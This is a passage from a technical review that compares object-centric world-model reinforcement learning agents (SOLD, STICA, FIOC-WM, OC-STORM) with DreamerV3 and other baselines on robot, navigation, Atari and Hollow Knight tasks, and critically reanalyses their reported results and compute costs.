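SOLD first trains SAVi, the slot encoder for video, for 400,000 gradient steps to reconstruct frames from random episodes. The agent then starts to act, and every part of the system learns from its replayed experience, including SAVi, whose learning rate drops to about a third of its earlier value.

A transformer predicts the next set of slots $Z_{t+1}$ from all earlier slots and actions:

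$$\hat Z_{t+1}=p(Z_{0:t},a_{0:t})$$

During training, the transformer receives the slots of a few real frames and then predicts several frames in a row, using its own predictions as input. If $e$ is SAVi's encoder, $d$ its decoder and $x_t$ the real image, the loss adds up two errors over the predicted frames:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}=\sum_t\Big[\lVert\hat Z_t-e(x_t)\rVert^2+\lVert d(\hat Z_t)-x_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

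The first term compares the predicted slots with the slots SAVi extracts from the real frame. This keeps the predictions in the format the policy learns to use. The second term compares the image decoded from the predicted slots with the real frame, because a small numerical error in a slot could still put a block in the wrong place.

The Slot Aggregation Transformer reads the history of slots for the reward predictor, actor and critic. At each time step, it also receives one learned output vector and four spare vectors for intermediate results. A built-in bias reduces attention to older slots, but the network can overcome it. In one example, the actor attends to a slot from 15 steps earlier, the last time the target was visible. A small feed-forward network converts the output vector into a reward, a value or an action.

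SOLD's actor and critic learn from imagined trajectories of 15 steps, as DreamerV3's do. Unlike DreamerV3, SOLD trains its actor to maximize the predicted return directly, so the learning signal must pass back through the predicted slots to the actions. This difference could partly explain any performance gap between the two agents.

### The eight tasks

The robot is an arm beside a table. In the Reach tasks, it must move its gripper to a target sphere. In the Push tasks, it must slide a block to a marked position, and in the Pick tasks that position can be above the table. An episode counts as a success if the gripper or block is within 5 cm of its goal at the last step.

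The agent gets a reward at every step, unlike in Yoon and colleagues' tasks. For Reach, the reward is $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres. It falls from 0.37 at 5 cm to 0.02 at 20 cm. For Push and Pick, 90% of the maximum reward depends on the block's distance from its goal and 10% on the gripper's distance from the block.

The tasks also differ in how the agent recognizes the target:

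- **Specific.** The target is red, and up to four objects of other colours may be present.
- **Specific-Relative.** The target is whichever object is closest to red.
- **Distinct.** The target is the one object among three to five that differs in colour from the rest.
- **Distinct-Groups.** The target is the only one of five objects whose colour appears once.

Mosbach and colleagues compared SOLD with a 12-million-parameter DreamerV3, chosen to match SOLD's size, and the default 5-million-parameter TD-MPC2. They trained each agent with three random seeds. The success rates below come from the final ICML 2025 paper and match the earlier preprint. The ± values are standard deviations.

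| Task | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-Specific | 97.9% ± 0 | 87.4% ± 1 | 97.6% ± 0 | 83.2% ± 2 |
| Reach-Specific-Relative | 91.1% ± 2 | 45.6% ± 6 | 79.1% ± 1 | 39.2% ± 3 |
| Push-Specific | 82.8% ± 2 | 97.1% ± 1 | 72.7% ± 3 | 75.2% ± 2 |
| Pick-Specific | 85.8% ± 7 | 96.7% ± 1 | 87.6% ± 2 | 22.9% ± 11 |
| **Specific average** | 89.4% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% |
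| Reach-Distinct | 91.8% ± 1 | 14.6% ± 6 | 31.4% ± 3 | 11.3% ± 1 |
| Reach-Distinct-Groups | 69.6% ± 2 | 13.9% ± 2 | 15.7% ± 2 | 5.1% ± 1 |
| Push-Distinct | 80.6% ± 5 | 70.0% ± 5 | 12.2% ± 5 | 10.5% ± 1 |
| Pick-Distinct | 56.4% ± 25 | 33.9% ± 36 | 9.8% ± 1 | 0.7% ± 0 |
| **Distinct average** | 74.6% | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% |

### Gains and losses

SOLD has the best average in both groups, but its lead over DreamerV3 on the Specific tasks comes entirely from Reach-Specific-Relative, where the agent has to compare shades of colour. On the other three Specific tasks, DreamerV3 averages 93.7%, SOLD 88.8% and TD-MPC2 86.0%.

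DreamerV3 leads SOLD by 14.3 percentage points on Push-Specific, far more than the variation between seeds. Its 10.9-point lead on Pick-Specific is less certain because SOLD's runs varied more. TD-MPC2 also scores slightly higher than SOLD on that task. The abstract's statement that SOLD outperforms both agents across a range of multi-object tasks is therefore too broad. SOLD's performance is described more cautiously in the results section, as "competitive or superior".

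SOLD succeeds about as often when it has to push the odd-one-out block (80.6%) as when it has to push a red one (82.8%), which suggests that its failures come mostly from moving the block rather than choosing it. DreamerV3 drops from 97.1% on the red block to 70.0% on the odd one out, which suggests that its failures on the latter come mostly from choosing the block.

Even so, a score of 70.0% means that an unstructured latent can support an odd-one-out decision. DreamerV3's score of 14.6% on Reach-Distinct is therefore puzzling, because that task needs the same comparison and no pushing. If scenes with three, four and five objects are equally common, an agent that reliably reached a random object would succeed about 26% of the time. DreamerV3's low score may therefore come from a failure in training rather than a limit on what its latent can represent. The two Reach tasks also account for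 most of SOLD's advantage on the Distinct average, since its lead is only 10.6 points on Push-Distinct and 22.5 on Pick-Distinct.

The result on Pick-Distinct is too noisy to show which agent is better. The gap is 22.5 points, but with only three seeds per agent, its standard error is about 25 points. The large spread suggests that both agents sometimes learn the task well and sometimes mostly fail. For example, runs of 7%, 20% and 75% would produce roughly DreamerV3's mean and standard deviation. More seeds would be needed to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

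SOLD compares better with the baselines on learning speed than on final success. Mosbach and colleagues report that SOLD was more sample-efficient than both baselines on every task except Reach-Specific, even after accounting for the pretraining frames. DreamerV3 still had higher final success on Push-Specific and Pick-Specific, but it may have caught up late in training. The results could also differ because the learning curves show return, which is higher if the block reaches its goal early, while the success rate depends only on the last step. An agent could move blocks quickly and still leave more of them just outside the 5 cm limit.

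### How much of the gain comes from slots

To isolate the effect of object structure, Mosbach and colleagues replaced SAVi with a convolutional autoencoder that compresses the image into one vector of 512 numbers. They enlarged the other modules to compensate, bringing the model to about 60 million parameters. Its average success rate was 55.1% on the Specific tasks and 6.9% on the Distinct tasks, 34 and 68 percentage points below SOLD.

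These differences overstate the advantage of slots over unstructured latents in general, because the ablated model is a weak unstructured baseline. DreamerV3, which also has no slots, beats it on all eight tasks with a fifth of the parameters. On Pick-Specific, DreamerV3 scores 96.7% and the ablated model 22.9%. SOLD's advantage over DreamerV3 is smaller, at about 8 points on the Specific tasks and 42 on the Distinct tasks.

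The ablation shows that SOLD's other components work badly without slots, as expected, because they were designed for sets of vectors. One part of the dynamics model relates the slots within each frame to one another, and it has nothing to relate when a frame is a single vector. The ablation removes both the division into several vectors and the grouping of those vectors by object. Giving the same transformers a grid of image patches would separate the two effects. In the model-free experiments, patches with a transformer failed on comparison tasks, but that doesn't mean they would fail in SOLD.

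### Frozen and fine-tuned slot encoders

In Mosbach and colleagues' example, the frozen encoder loses the green cube when the cube is lifted off the table, because random episodes rarely show a lifted block. In the scene where the encoder confuses a blue block with the arm, its output also wrongly shows part of the arm between the gripper's fingers.

Losing track of the block during the lift affects control as well as the images. Most of the reward in the Pick tasks depends on how close the block is to its goal. If the slot loses the block, the reward predictor can't estimate the lift's progress, and the actor can't learn to complete the lift from imagined trajectories.

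Fine-tuning repairs the reconstructions because successful lifts enter the replay data. But Mosbach and colleagues don't report the success rate of an agent with a frozen encoder, so the effect of fine-tuning on performance is unknown.

Fine-tuning also has a drawback, because the encoder can learn about lifted blocks only after the policy has lifted some. This may contribute to SOLD's lower score on Pick-Specific, but it can't explain the larger deficit on Push-Specific, where the blocks stay on the table.

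### Tasks not built around objects

Mosbach and colleagues also tested SOLD on four tasks from existing benchmarks. It succeeded in 100% of episodes on Button-Press and Hammer, two Meta-World robot tasks. They did not run DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2 on these tasks, so the result shows that slots can work with more complex shapes and textures, but not that they improve performance.

The other two tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum return is normally 1,000. In Cartpole Balance, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Finger Spin it spins an object with a simulated finger. The SOLD paper gives no baseline scores for these tasks either, but Hafner and colleagues published scores for several agents, as did *MuDreamer* (2024), which introduces a version of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstructing images.

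| Agent and source | Cartpole Balance | Finger Spin |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD, Mosbach and colleagues | 497 | 645 |
| DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues | 993 | 589 |
| DreamerV3, *MuDreamer* | 996 | 819 |
| DrQ-v2, Hafner and colleagues | 992 | 862 |
| PPO, Hafner and colleagues | 516 | 118 |

All the scores except SOLD's are for one million environment steps. Mosbach and colleagues don't state SOLD's training budget on these tasks, so the comparison is inexact. It still suggests a large drop in performance on Cartpole Balance, where SOLD scores about half as much as DreamerV3 and slightly less than PPO. DrQ-v2, a model-free agent without slots, also scores close to the maximum. The comparison on Finger Spin is inconclusive because one published DreamerV3 score is higher than SOLD's and the other is lower.

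The way SAVi divides the scene may explain why object structure didn't help with the cartpole. It uses one slot for the background and one for the cart, pole and shadow together, so a single vector holds all the information needed for control and there are no separate objects to compare. The agent still depends on a slot encoder to capture small changes in the pole's angle, and imprecision there may cause the low score. Mosbach and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

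### STICA: slots without pretraining

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) introduced STICA, an agent that learns its slots from its own experience, without pretraining. Five slots describe the objects, and a separate learned vector describes the unchanging background. STICA converts each slot into categorical codes like those in DreamerV3, predicts future codes with a transformer, and trains its policy on imagined trajectories.

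The policy also learns to ignore irrelevant slots. A small network gives each slot $k$ a score $p_k$ between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the decision. STICA multiplies the policy's attention to that slot by $p_k$. It multiplies the attention between slots $i$ and $j$ by

$$p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Relevant slots therefore exchange information mainly with other relevant slots. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this causal attention, although they explain that they mean dependence between vectors and not causal inference.

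STICA was tested on eight navigation tasks from Safety Gym, using images from the agent's viewpoint. In the Goal tasks, the agent drives to a green cylinder among obstacles. In the Button tasks, it must press a green button among yellow ones while cubes move around. "Point" and "Car" are two robot bodies, and level 2 has more objects than level 1. The table shows average returns over three runs of 100,000 steps. TWM is the unstructured transformer world model from which STICA was developed.

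| Task | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 13.63 | 19.13 | 9.89 | 8.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 8.87 | 6.50 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.09 | 16.32 | 16.89 | 2.57 |
| CarGoal2 | 18.27 | 15.30 | 17.25 | 1.24 |
| PointButton1 | 11.52 | 4.01 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| PointButton2 | 5.97 | 4.16 | 0.23 | 4.84 |
| CarButton1 | 9.65 | 5.20 | 3.79 | 1.90 |
| CarButton2 | 9.25 | 3.87 | 7.40 | 0.48 |
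| **Mean** | 12.38 | 10.20 | 8.39 | 3.73 |

Nishimoto and Matsubara give STICA's mean as 11.90 in the conference proceedings, but the eight scores average 12.38, as the preprint states.

STICA's results partly repeat SOLD's pattern. On the four Goal tasks, DreamerV3 averages 16.1 and STICA 15.7, so object structure brings no overall gain. On the four Button tasks, where the agent must pick out one button among several, STICA averages 9.1 and DreamerV3 4.3. DreamerV3 was the larger model, with 50 million parameters to STICA's 35 million.

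However, little of this gain comes from using slots in the world model. In an ablation on PointButton1 and CarButton1, Nishimoto and Matsubara found that an object-centric world model alone was only marginally better than TWM. Replacing the policy and value networks with transformers that read the slots improved performance noticeably, and adding causal attention improved it substantially. As in the model-free experiments, performance depends heavily on the network that turns slots into actions.

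STICA also led on three of Yoon and colleagues' tasks, again after 100,000 steps:

| Task | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | 73.7% | 67.7% | 72.7% | – |
| Object Interaction | 33.3% | 15.6% | 8.0% | – |
| Object Reaching | 86.7% | 69.7% | 77.2% | 59.0% |

These scores reflect early learning, since Yoon and colleagues trained their agents for 2 million steps. The PPO agent with a CNN eventually reached 78.4% on Object Interaction, so STICA's lead there may not last. Nishimoto and Matsubara left out the two comparison tasks because those tasks didn't fit the purpose of causal attention. An agent that has to find the odd one out can't treat the other objects as irrelevant. There are therefore no STICA results on the kind of task where slots had shown their clearest advantage.

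### FIOC-WM: slots with a model of interactions

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, added more structure. Their model, FIOC-WM, applies Slot Attention to features from a pretrained vision network such as DINOv2. It then divides each object's description into constant properties $c^i$, such as colour, and changing properties $d^i$, such as position. Leaving out random noise, the changing part follows

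$$d^i_{t+1}=f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t,c^i,a_t)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_t(i)}f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t,d^j_t,c^j)$$

The set $\mathcal N_t(i)$ contains only the objects interacting with object $i$ at time $t$. When a robot moves a kettle, for example, the model can leave the distant microwave out of the calculation.

The agent uses interactions between objects as subgoals. A high-level policy chooses which objects should interact next, such as the arm and the kettle, and a low-level policy makes them interact. The table shows success rates on individual tasks. EIT is an object-centric agent without a world model.

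| Task | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, push two cubes | 95% | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| Fetch, use two switches | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Franka Kitchen, task 1 | 82% | 75% | 83% | 69% |
| Franka Kitchen, task 2 | 79% | 68% | 73% | 75% |
| i-Gibson, grasp a peach | 76% | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| i-Gibson, cut a peach | 72% | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| Libero, task 1 | 81% | 65% | 76% | 78% |
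| Libero, task 2 | 74% | 58% | 65% | 69% |

The agents are almost equal on the simple Fetch tasks. FIOC-WM has its largest lead over DreamerV3 on Libero, where the robot must put five household objects in a basket. Many of the other gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On i-Gibson, for instance, DreamerV3's standard deviation is 19 points.

Several parts of FIOC-WM other than its slots contribute to the lead. On the first Libero task, where DreamerV3 scores 65%, Feng and colleagues measured what happens when they remove or change one part at a time:

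| Version of FIOC-WM | Success on Libero |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81% |
| Without separating constant and changing properties | 77% |
| With every object always interacting | 63% |
| Without the high-level policy | 58% |
| With random actions for offline training | 64% |

Any one of the last three changes eliminates the lead over DreamerV3, even though all three versions keep their slots. The pretrained vision features matter less. Giving DreamerV3 the same kind of features raised its Libero score from 65% to 69%.

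FIOC-WM's training data also gives it an advantage in the comparison. For all the robot tasks, its world model learned from 2,000 episodes collected by trained DreamerV3 policies. Anyone starting from scratch would first have to train DreamerV3 or find competent demonstrations elsewhere. The training steps that Feng and colleagues list for the tasks don't include this preliminary work.

The same data helps explain why a frozen encoder can work in one agent and fail in another. By default, FIOC-WM's world model stays fixed while the agent learns online, and updating it raised average success on the eight tasks only from 82.1% to 82.8%. FIOC-WM's offline data already included successful behaviour, so its policy later encountered fewer unfamiliar situations than SOLD's. The drop to 64% with random data fits this explanation, although the low-level policy was also trained on that data, which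 may account for part of the drop.

FIOC-WM's clearest advantage appears when the number of objects changes. Feng and colleagues trained agents on Fetch with three objects and tested them with more:

| Objects in the test | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| 6 | 81% | 54% | 62% | 77% |
| 8 | 70% | 44% | 53% | 62% |

DreamerV3 starts slightly ahead but loses 52 points with eight objects, while FIOC-WM loses 23. EIT also loses far fewer points than DreamerV3, so object structure seems to help here even without a world model.

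Other generalization results are less clear. With more objects and new colours on Libero, FIOC-WM scores 70% and DreamerV3 58%. FIOC-WM drops 11 points from the original task and DreamerV3 drops 7, so FIOC-WM's higher score reflects its better performance on the original task. When the colours change on Fetch, TD-MPC2 scores 95%, EIT 92% and FIOC-WM 91%, which contradicts the paper's statement that FIOC-WM is consistently better on every generalization task.

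### Training time

The papers report too little about training time to calculate how much more computation slots require. *MuDreamer* reports that DreamerV3 takes about 15 hours to train for one million steps of a simulated walking task on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. STICA takes about five days for 100,000 steps on an A100, a data-centre processor. That is eight times as long for a tenth as many steps. The tasks and the amount of training per step differ, so slots may not cause the whole difference.

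Feng and colleagues report 6 hours for Franka Kitchen and 8 hours for Libero, both on one A100. Fetch took 8 hours and i-Gibson 9, each on six RTX 4090 cards. They don't report how long it took to train the DreamerV3 policies that collected the data.

Mosbach and colleagues trained SOLD on a single A100 but don't say for how long. SOLD's architecture suggests that each update takes more computation than one in DreamerV3, even though both agents have 12 million parameters. With eight slots, every time step adds 13 vectors to the Slot Aggregation Transformer's input: the slots, the output vector and the four spare vectors. After 15 steps, the transformer processes 195 vectors, whereas DreamerV3's actor receives only the current state.

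## OC-STORM on Atari and Hollow Knight

SOLD and FIOC-WM must discover objects without labels, which is easiest when the objects are large and few. In many Atari games, the most important object is a ball or bullet only a pixel or two wide. In *Objects Matter*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) have a person mark the important objects in a few frames, and a pretrained segmentation network then finds them in the rest. Their agent, OC-STORM, gives the resulting object vectors to STORM, a transformer-based relative of DreamerV3, along with the usual image. The work appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*.

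### Why small objects get lost

DreamerV3 and STORM shape their latents largely by reconstructing the image. In its simplest form, the reconstruction loss is the squared error summed over pixels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{p}(\hat x_p-x_p)^2$$

Here $x_p$ is the true brightness of pixel $p$ and $\hat x_p$ the reconstructed one. Every pixel has the same weight, so a large background dominates the sum. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *DyMoDreamer* that the ball in Pong covers about one pixel. A 64 by 64 frame has 4,096 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving out the ball adds at most 1 to the loss. Getting every pixel wrong by 0.02, an error few viewers would notice, adds about 1.6. The model can therefore reduce the loss more by correcting small background errors than by drawing the ball, even though the outcome of the game depends on the ball.

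Slots can have the same problem. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) applies slots to patch features for robot control and reports that small cubes cover so few patches that they often merge into the robot or the background. It addresses this by training the slots with masks from SAM2, a pretrained segmentation network. OC-STORM goes further and relies entirely on such a network to find objects.

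### From annotated frames to a policy

Someone first decides which objects matter in a game and outlines them by hand, making six annotation masks for each Atari game and 12 for each Hollow Knight boss. Each Atari game has two to four of these objects. In Pong, they are the two paddles and the ball.

Cutie, a network that tracks objects through video, keeps the annotated frames in memory and searches each new frame for the same objects. Its weights stay frozen, and its training data included no frames from these games. For each object, Cutie pools image features under eight masks that cover different aspects of the object, and OC-STORM joins the eight results into one vector of 2,048 numbers. The features carry position information, so the vector should describe both the object's location and its appearance. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training a decoder to redraw frames of Boxing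 from the two boxers' vectors, and the decoder reproduced the boxers' poses and positions. If Cutie loses track of an object, OC-STORM sets that object's vector to zero. OC-STORM can also use SAM2 instead of Cutie.

The world model receives these vectors together with the image, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Cutie works on frames of 420 by 320, so a vector can keep detail that the small image loses. An autoencoder compresses each vector into 16 categorical variables with 16 codes each, and the image into 32 variables with 32 codes each. It reconstructs each vector separately, so an object's weight in the loss no longer depends on its area.

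A transformer then predicts the next codes with spatial and temporal attention, much as in SOLD, and treats the image as another object. Without the object vectors, the model reduces to STORM, so STORM is a close baseline. In both versions, the policy learns from imagined trajectories of 16 steps.

Annotation also removes the ordering problem that slots have. The ball's vector is always in the same place in the input, so OC-STORM's actor and critic can be ordinary feed-forward networks that read the vectors one after another. In Pong, an attention-based policy learned to return the ball just as quickly but took longer to learn to score. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, where slots had no fixed order, it was the feed-forward network that failed.

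The policy also receives information from the image, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent with both inputs can ignore the objects and use only the image. Someone inspecting the model can tell which vector represents the ball, but not whether the policy relies on it. The main experiments therefore test whether object representations help when added to an unstructured latent, which is an easier test than whether they can replace it.

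### Scores on 26 Atari games

The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 interactions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. That is about two hours of play per game. To make the games comparable, researchers convert each score into a human-normalized score:

$$\text{HNS}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

In the game Hero, random play scores 1,027 and the human reference player 30,826, according to the reference table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). STORM scores 11,434 and OC-STORM 6,441, so their normalized scores are

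$$\frac{11{,}434-1{,}027}{30{,}826-1{,}027}=34.9\%,\qquad \frac{6{,}441-1{,}027}{30{,}826-1{,}027}=18.2\%$$

Adding objects thus cut STORM's normalized score on Hero by almost half. Across all 26 games, however, with five seeds per game, it raised the mean normalized score from 114.2% to 134.8% for STORM and from 106.6% to 119.4% for a version built on DreamerV3. STORM's median barely changed, from 42.5% to 43.8%.

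OC-STORM beat STORM in 18 games and lost in 7. Both scored zero in Freeway, where the agent gets no reward until it crosses a busy road. Knowing where the cars are helps little if the agent never finds a reward to learn from. The table gives normalized scores, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results for each game, for the games with the largest changes and a few with smaller ones.

| Game | STORM | OC-STORM | Change in points |
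|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 461% | 760% | +299 |
| Boxing | 676% | 768% | +92 |
| Road Runner | 189% | 261% | +72 |
| Breakout | 136% | 176% | +40 |
| Kangaroo | 116% | 140% | +24 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 18% | 32% | +14 |
| Pong | 111% | 117% | +6 |
| Battle Zone | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| Hero | 35% | 18% | −17 |
| Assault | 222% | 202% | −20 |
| James Bond | 138% | 116% | −22 |
| Gopher | 234% | 195% | −39 |

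Krull accounts for more than half of the rise in the mean. Without it, STORM averages 100.4% and OC-STORM 109.8%, a gain of 9 percentage points instead of 21. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) names Krull, Boxing and Breakout as examples of easy games that inflate the mean. In Boxing, the human reference player scores only 12 points more than random play, so each extra point adds 8 percentage points to the normalized score. OC-STORM's 11 extra points in Boxing therefore affect the mean more than five times as much as the 5,000 points it lost in Hero.

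The median has the opposite weakness, because with 26 games it depends on only two of them. For STORM, these are Hero and Up N Down. For OC-STORM, Q*bert replaces Hero with a similar score, so the median hardly changes even though most games improved. Averaging the middle 14 games for each agent avoids both problems and gives about 64% for STORM and 72% for OC-STORM, a moderate gain from adding objects.

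### Games made of objects and games made of walls

Zhang and colleagues expected object representations to help most where the segmentation network can detect everything that matters, and their results fit this expectation. In games where all relevant objects are detectable, adding these representations raised STORM's mean score from 147.7% to 186.2%. In the other games, the mean rose only from 80.8% to 83.4%.

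The size of this contrast depends on which group includes Krull. The preprint listed Krull among the games whose key information Cutie cannot fully represent as objects. The later analysis must have moved it to the first group, because its gain is far too large to be consistent with the second group's small average improvement. Both pairs of averages imply 13 games per group, so leaving out Krull reduces the first group's gain from 38.5 points to about 17.

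The preprint's original grouping gives a similar estimate. Without Krull, the 15 games made of objects gain about 16 points on average, and the other ten lose about 1. Zhang and colleagues' explanation therefore holds up under either grouping, though the effect is less than half as large as the later averages suggest.

OC-STORM has trouble with walls because an object vector describes a thing rather than the layout of a scene. In Gopher, the player defends carrots against a gopher that digs tunnels, and Zhang and colleagues describe the tunnel as critical but hard to encode as an object. OC-STORM still receives the image, which shows the tunnel, but it learns to encode that image with the same reconstruction loss that tends to lose detail. In Hero, the player has to find a way through mine shafts, so walls may also explain OC-STORM's weaker result there.

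They can't explain every loss. The preprint listed Assault and James Bond among the games that objects can fully describe, yet performance on both fell by about 20 points. Adding objects also gives the world model more to predict, which could slow learning if the image already contained what the agent needed. With only five runs per game, some of the losses may be due to chance.

Another problem is that Cutie tracks one object at a time. If a scene contains several objects that look alike, such as the dots in Ms. Pac-Man, Cutie may miss some or describe them all with one vector. OC-STORM still improved on that game, perhaps because the dots remain visible in the image and the more important objects are easier to track.

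This weakness would matter more in Yoon and colleagues' odd-one-out tasks. OC-STORM's method might well lose the advantage slots had there, because duplicates are hard to recognize if they share a vector. Marking the target in advance wouldn't help, because the target changes between episodes.

### Vectors, masks and pixels

Zhang and colleagues also compared Cutie's object vectors with its masks as input. The masks show only which pixels belong to each object. The vectors generally did better, and the masks did not improve on plain STORM.

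The likely reason is that STORM's image encoder takes 64 by 64 pixels, and masks shrunk to that size are too coarse for small objects. A one-pixel ball gives a one-pixel mask, which adds almost nothing to the image. Cutie's vectors summarize the frame at a much higher resolution and include an object's appearance, such as whether a boxer is standing or punching. Running STORM on larger masks would preserve more detail but take much more computation.

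The objects-only ablation is the closest the experiments come to replacing an unstructured latent. In some games, the agent learned faster and performed better with the object vectors alone than with the vectors and the image together. In most games the combination was better, especially in Hollow Knight. These results show that a few vectors can be enough when the game consists of a few objects, but that Cutie sometimes loses information the image would supply.

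Masks can work well in other experiments. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on Atari frames in which everything except the objects was blacked out. These agents matched or beat agents that saw ordinary pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with masked frames scored 5,880 without seeing the maze, compared with 3,174 for the agent with ordinary pixels. Giving each class of object its own binary image raised the score to 7,188.

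Two differences probably explain why the results conflict. First, Blüml and colleagues used masks to remove distractions, while Zhang and colleagues added masks to an image that kept its background. Second, PPO has no reconstruction loss, so a small object doesn't have to compete with the background for space in the latent.

Vectors are not always the safer choice. Blüml and colleagues tested an agent that received a list of object properties, such as position and size, and it won Pong by the maximum of 21 points. When the opponent stopped moving while the ball travelled away from it, the same agent lost by 21, while an agent with masked frames still won by 20. These properties differ from Cutie's learned features, but the result shows that a policy can learn a bad shortcut even from a clean description of the objects.

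### How FOCUS uses masks

Zhang and colleagues present their mask experiment as a test of the approach in *FOCUS* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023), but FOCUS uses masks only as training targets. Its encoder takes camera images, depth and the robot's joint readings, and the world model compresses them into one latent. A small network then extracts a separate vector for each object from that latent, and a decoder is trained to redraw each object and mark its pixels. Zhang and colleagues instead describe FOCUS as an agent that feeds masks into DreamerV2.

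The failure of mask inputs in STORM is therefore weak evidence about FOCUS. FOCUS still predicts the future in an unstructured way, and its object vectors mainly force the latent to keep information about objects. Kim describes the object structure in FOCUS as a tool for control, not interpretability.

Ferraro and colleagues compared FOCUS with DreamerV2 on three simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. FOCUS learned to lift a cube faster. Its final reward was about 10% higher for stacking cubes and 35% higher for turning a tap. DreamerV2's reconstructions reduced a banana to a yellow spot and made a can almost invisible, while FOCUS drew both more accurately. FOCUS reduces this problem with reconstruction loss by giving each object its own target. DreamerV2 never received the masks, so the extra supervision could explain the gain even if separate vectors didn't help.

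Zhang and colleagues also tested OC-STORM on robot control, using Meta-World's simulated arm. Their strongest evidence outside Atari comes from Hollow Knight, a modern video game.

### Boss fights in Hollow Knight

Hollow Knight is a 2017 side-scrolling action game with detailed, moving scenery. Zhang and colleagues tested OC-STORM on six of its boss fights, in which the player has to hit a large enemy while dodging its attacks. They chose these fights because the background matters little and few objects look alike, so the test favours their method.

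Both agents trained for 100,000 steps, about three hours of play, with three seeds per boss. They got a reward for every hit they landed. During training, their world models treated being hit as the end of the episode, which pushed the agents to deal as much damage as possible without taking any.

| Boss | Return, STORM | Return, OC-STORM | Wins, STORM | Wins, OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God Tamer | 35.0 | 41.7 | 70.0% | 55.0% |
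| Hornet Protector | 28.1 | 32.4 | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Mage Lord | 19.6 | 28.0 | 5.0% | 48.0% |
| Mantis Lords | 33.2 | 35.2 | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Mawlek | 36.9 | 37.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Pure Vessel | 8.9 | 15.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pure Vessel, 400,000 steps | 25.3 | 35.0 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

OC-STORM had a higher return than STORM against every Hollow Knight boss tested, so its advantage was more consistent than on Atari. The gain was large against Mage Lord and negligible against Mawlek, which STORM already beat almost every time.

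The win rates are less consistent. Against God Tamer, OC-STORM landed more hits but won less often. An agent rewarded for hits can deal more damage on average while losing more of the close fights. With only 60 fights per agent, the drop from 70% to 55% could also be chance. The rise from 5% to 48% against Mage Lord is too large to be chance, unless the three training runs differed greatly.

In the Mantis Lords fight, two identical lords attack at once, and Cutie sometimes loses track of one. OC-STORM still won more often than STORM, so imperfect tracking doesn't necessarily remove the benefit.

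These tests leave out DreamerV3 and compare OC-STORM only with a light version of STORM. They suggest that object-centric latents help more when the scenery is complicated. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary world models can already simulate many Atari games almost perfectly.

### What the objects cost

Six masks per game take little manual work, and the whole Atari benchmark needs only 156. Using fewer makes the agent less reliable, because with too few examples Cutie may lose track of a boxer who throws a punch or a paddle that is partly off the screen. The masks therefore have to cover an object's different states, and someone must first find frames that show them.

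Choosing the objects requires more knowledge than drawing the masks. The person has to know that the ball matters in Pong and the score display does not, which an ordinary agent must learn from rewards. Zhang and colleagues compare this to telling a human player the rules. The comparison is fair for a game that someone already understands, but part of OC-STORM's gain may come from this hint, which the baseline agents don't get, and not from representing objects separately. The number of objects is also fixed in advance for each game, so a new type of enemy would need new annotations and a new model.

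Naming objects in text could take less work than drawing masks by hand. *SegDAC* (2025) describes an agent that finds objects this way, from a short list of concept words. Someone still has to choose the words, and Zhang and colleagues report that a similar text-based detector struggles with abstract cases such as the player's character in a video game.

OC-STORM takes moderately longer to train than STORM. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, STORM takes 3.67 hours to train on one Atari game, while OC-STORM with three objects takes 6.27 hours, or 71% longer. The reported speeds imply that about 0.8 of the extra 2.6 hours comes from slower play, which includes running Cutie on every frame. The other 1.8 hours come from training a world model that has more vectors to predict. Using only the objects takes 4.46 hours, so most of the extra time comes from processing the objects and the image together.

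Computation time grows with the number of objects. On the faster RTX 4090, a training step takes 180 milliseconds with two objects and 332 with ten, while Cutie's time per frame rises only from 11 to 15 milliseconds. OC-STORM still needs little compute by the standards of Atari world models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes 0.2 GPU-days per game, compared with 0.1 for DreamerV3 and 2.9 for DIAMOND, which predicts images with a diffusion model.

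### Comparison with stronger agents

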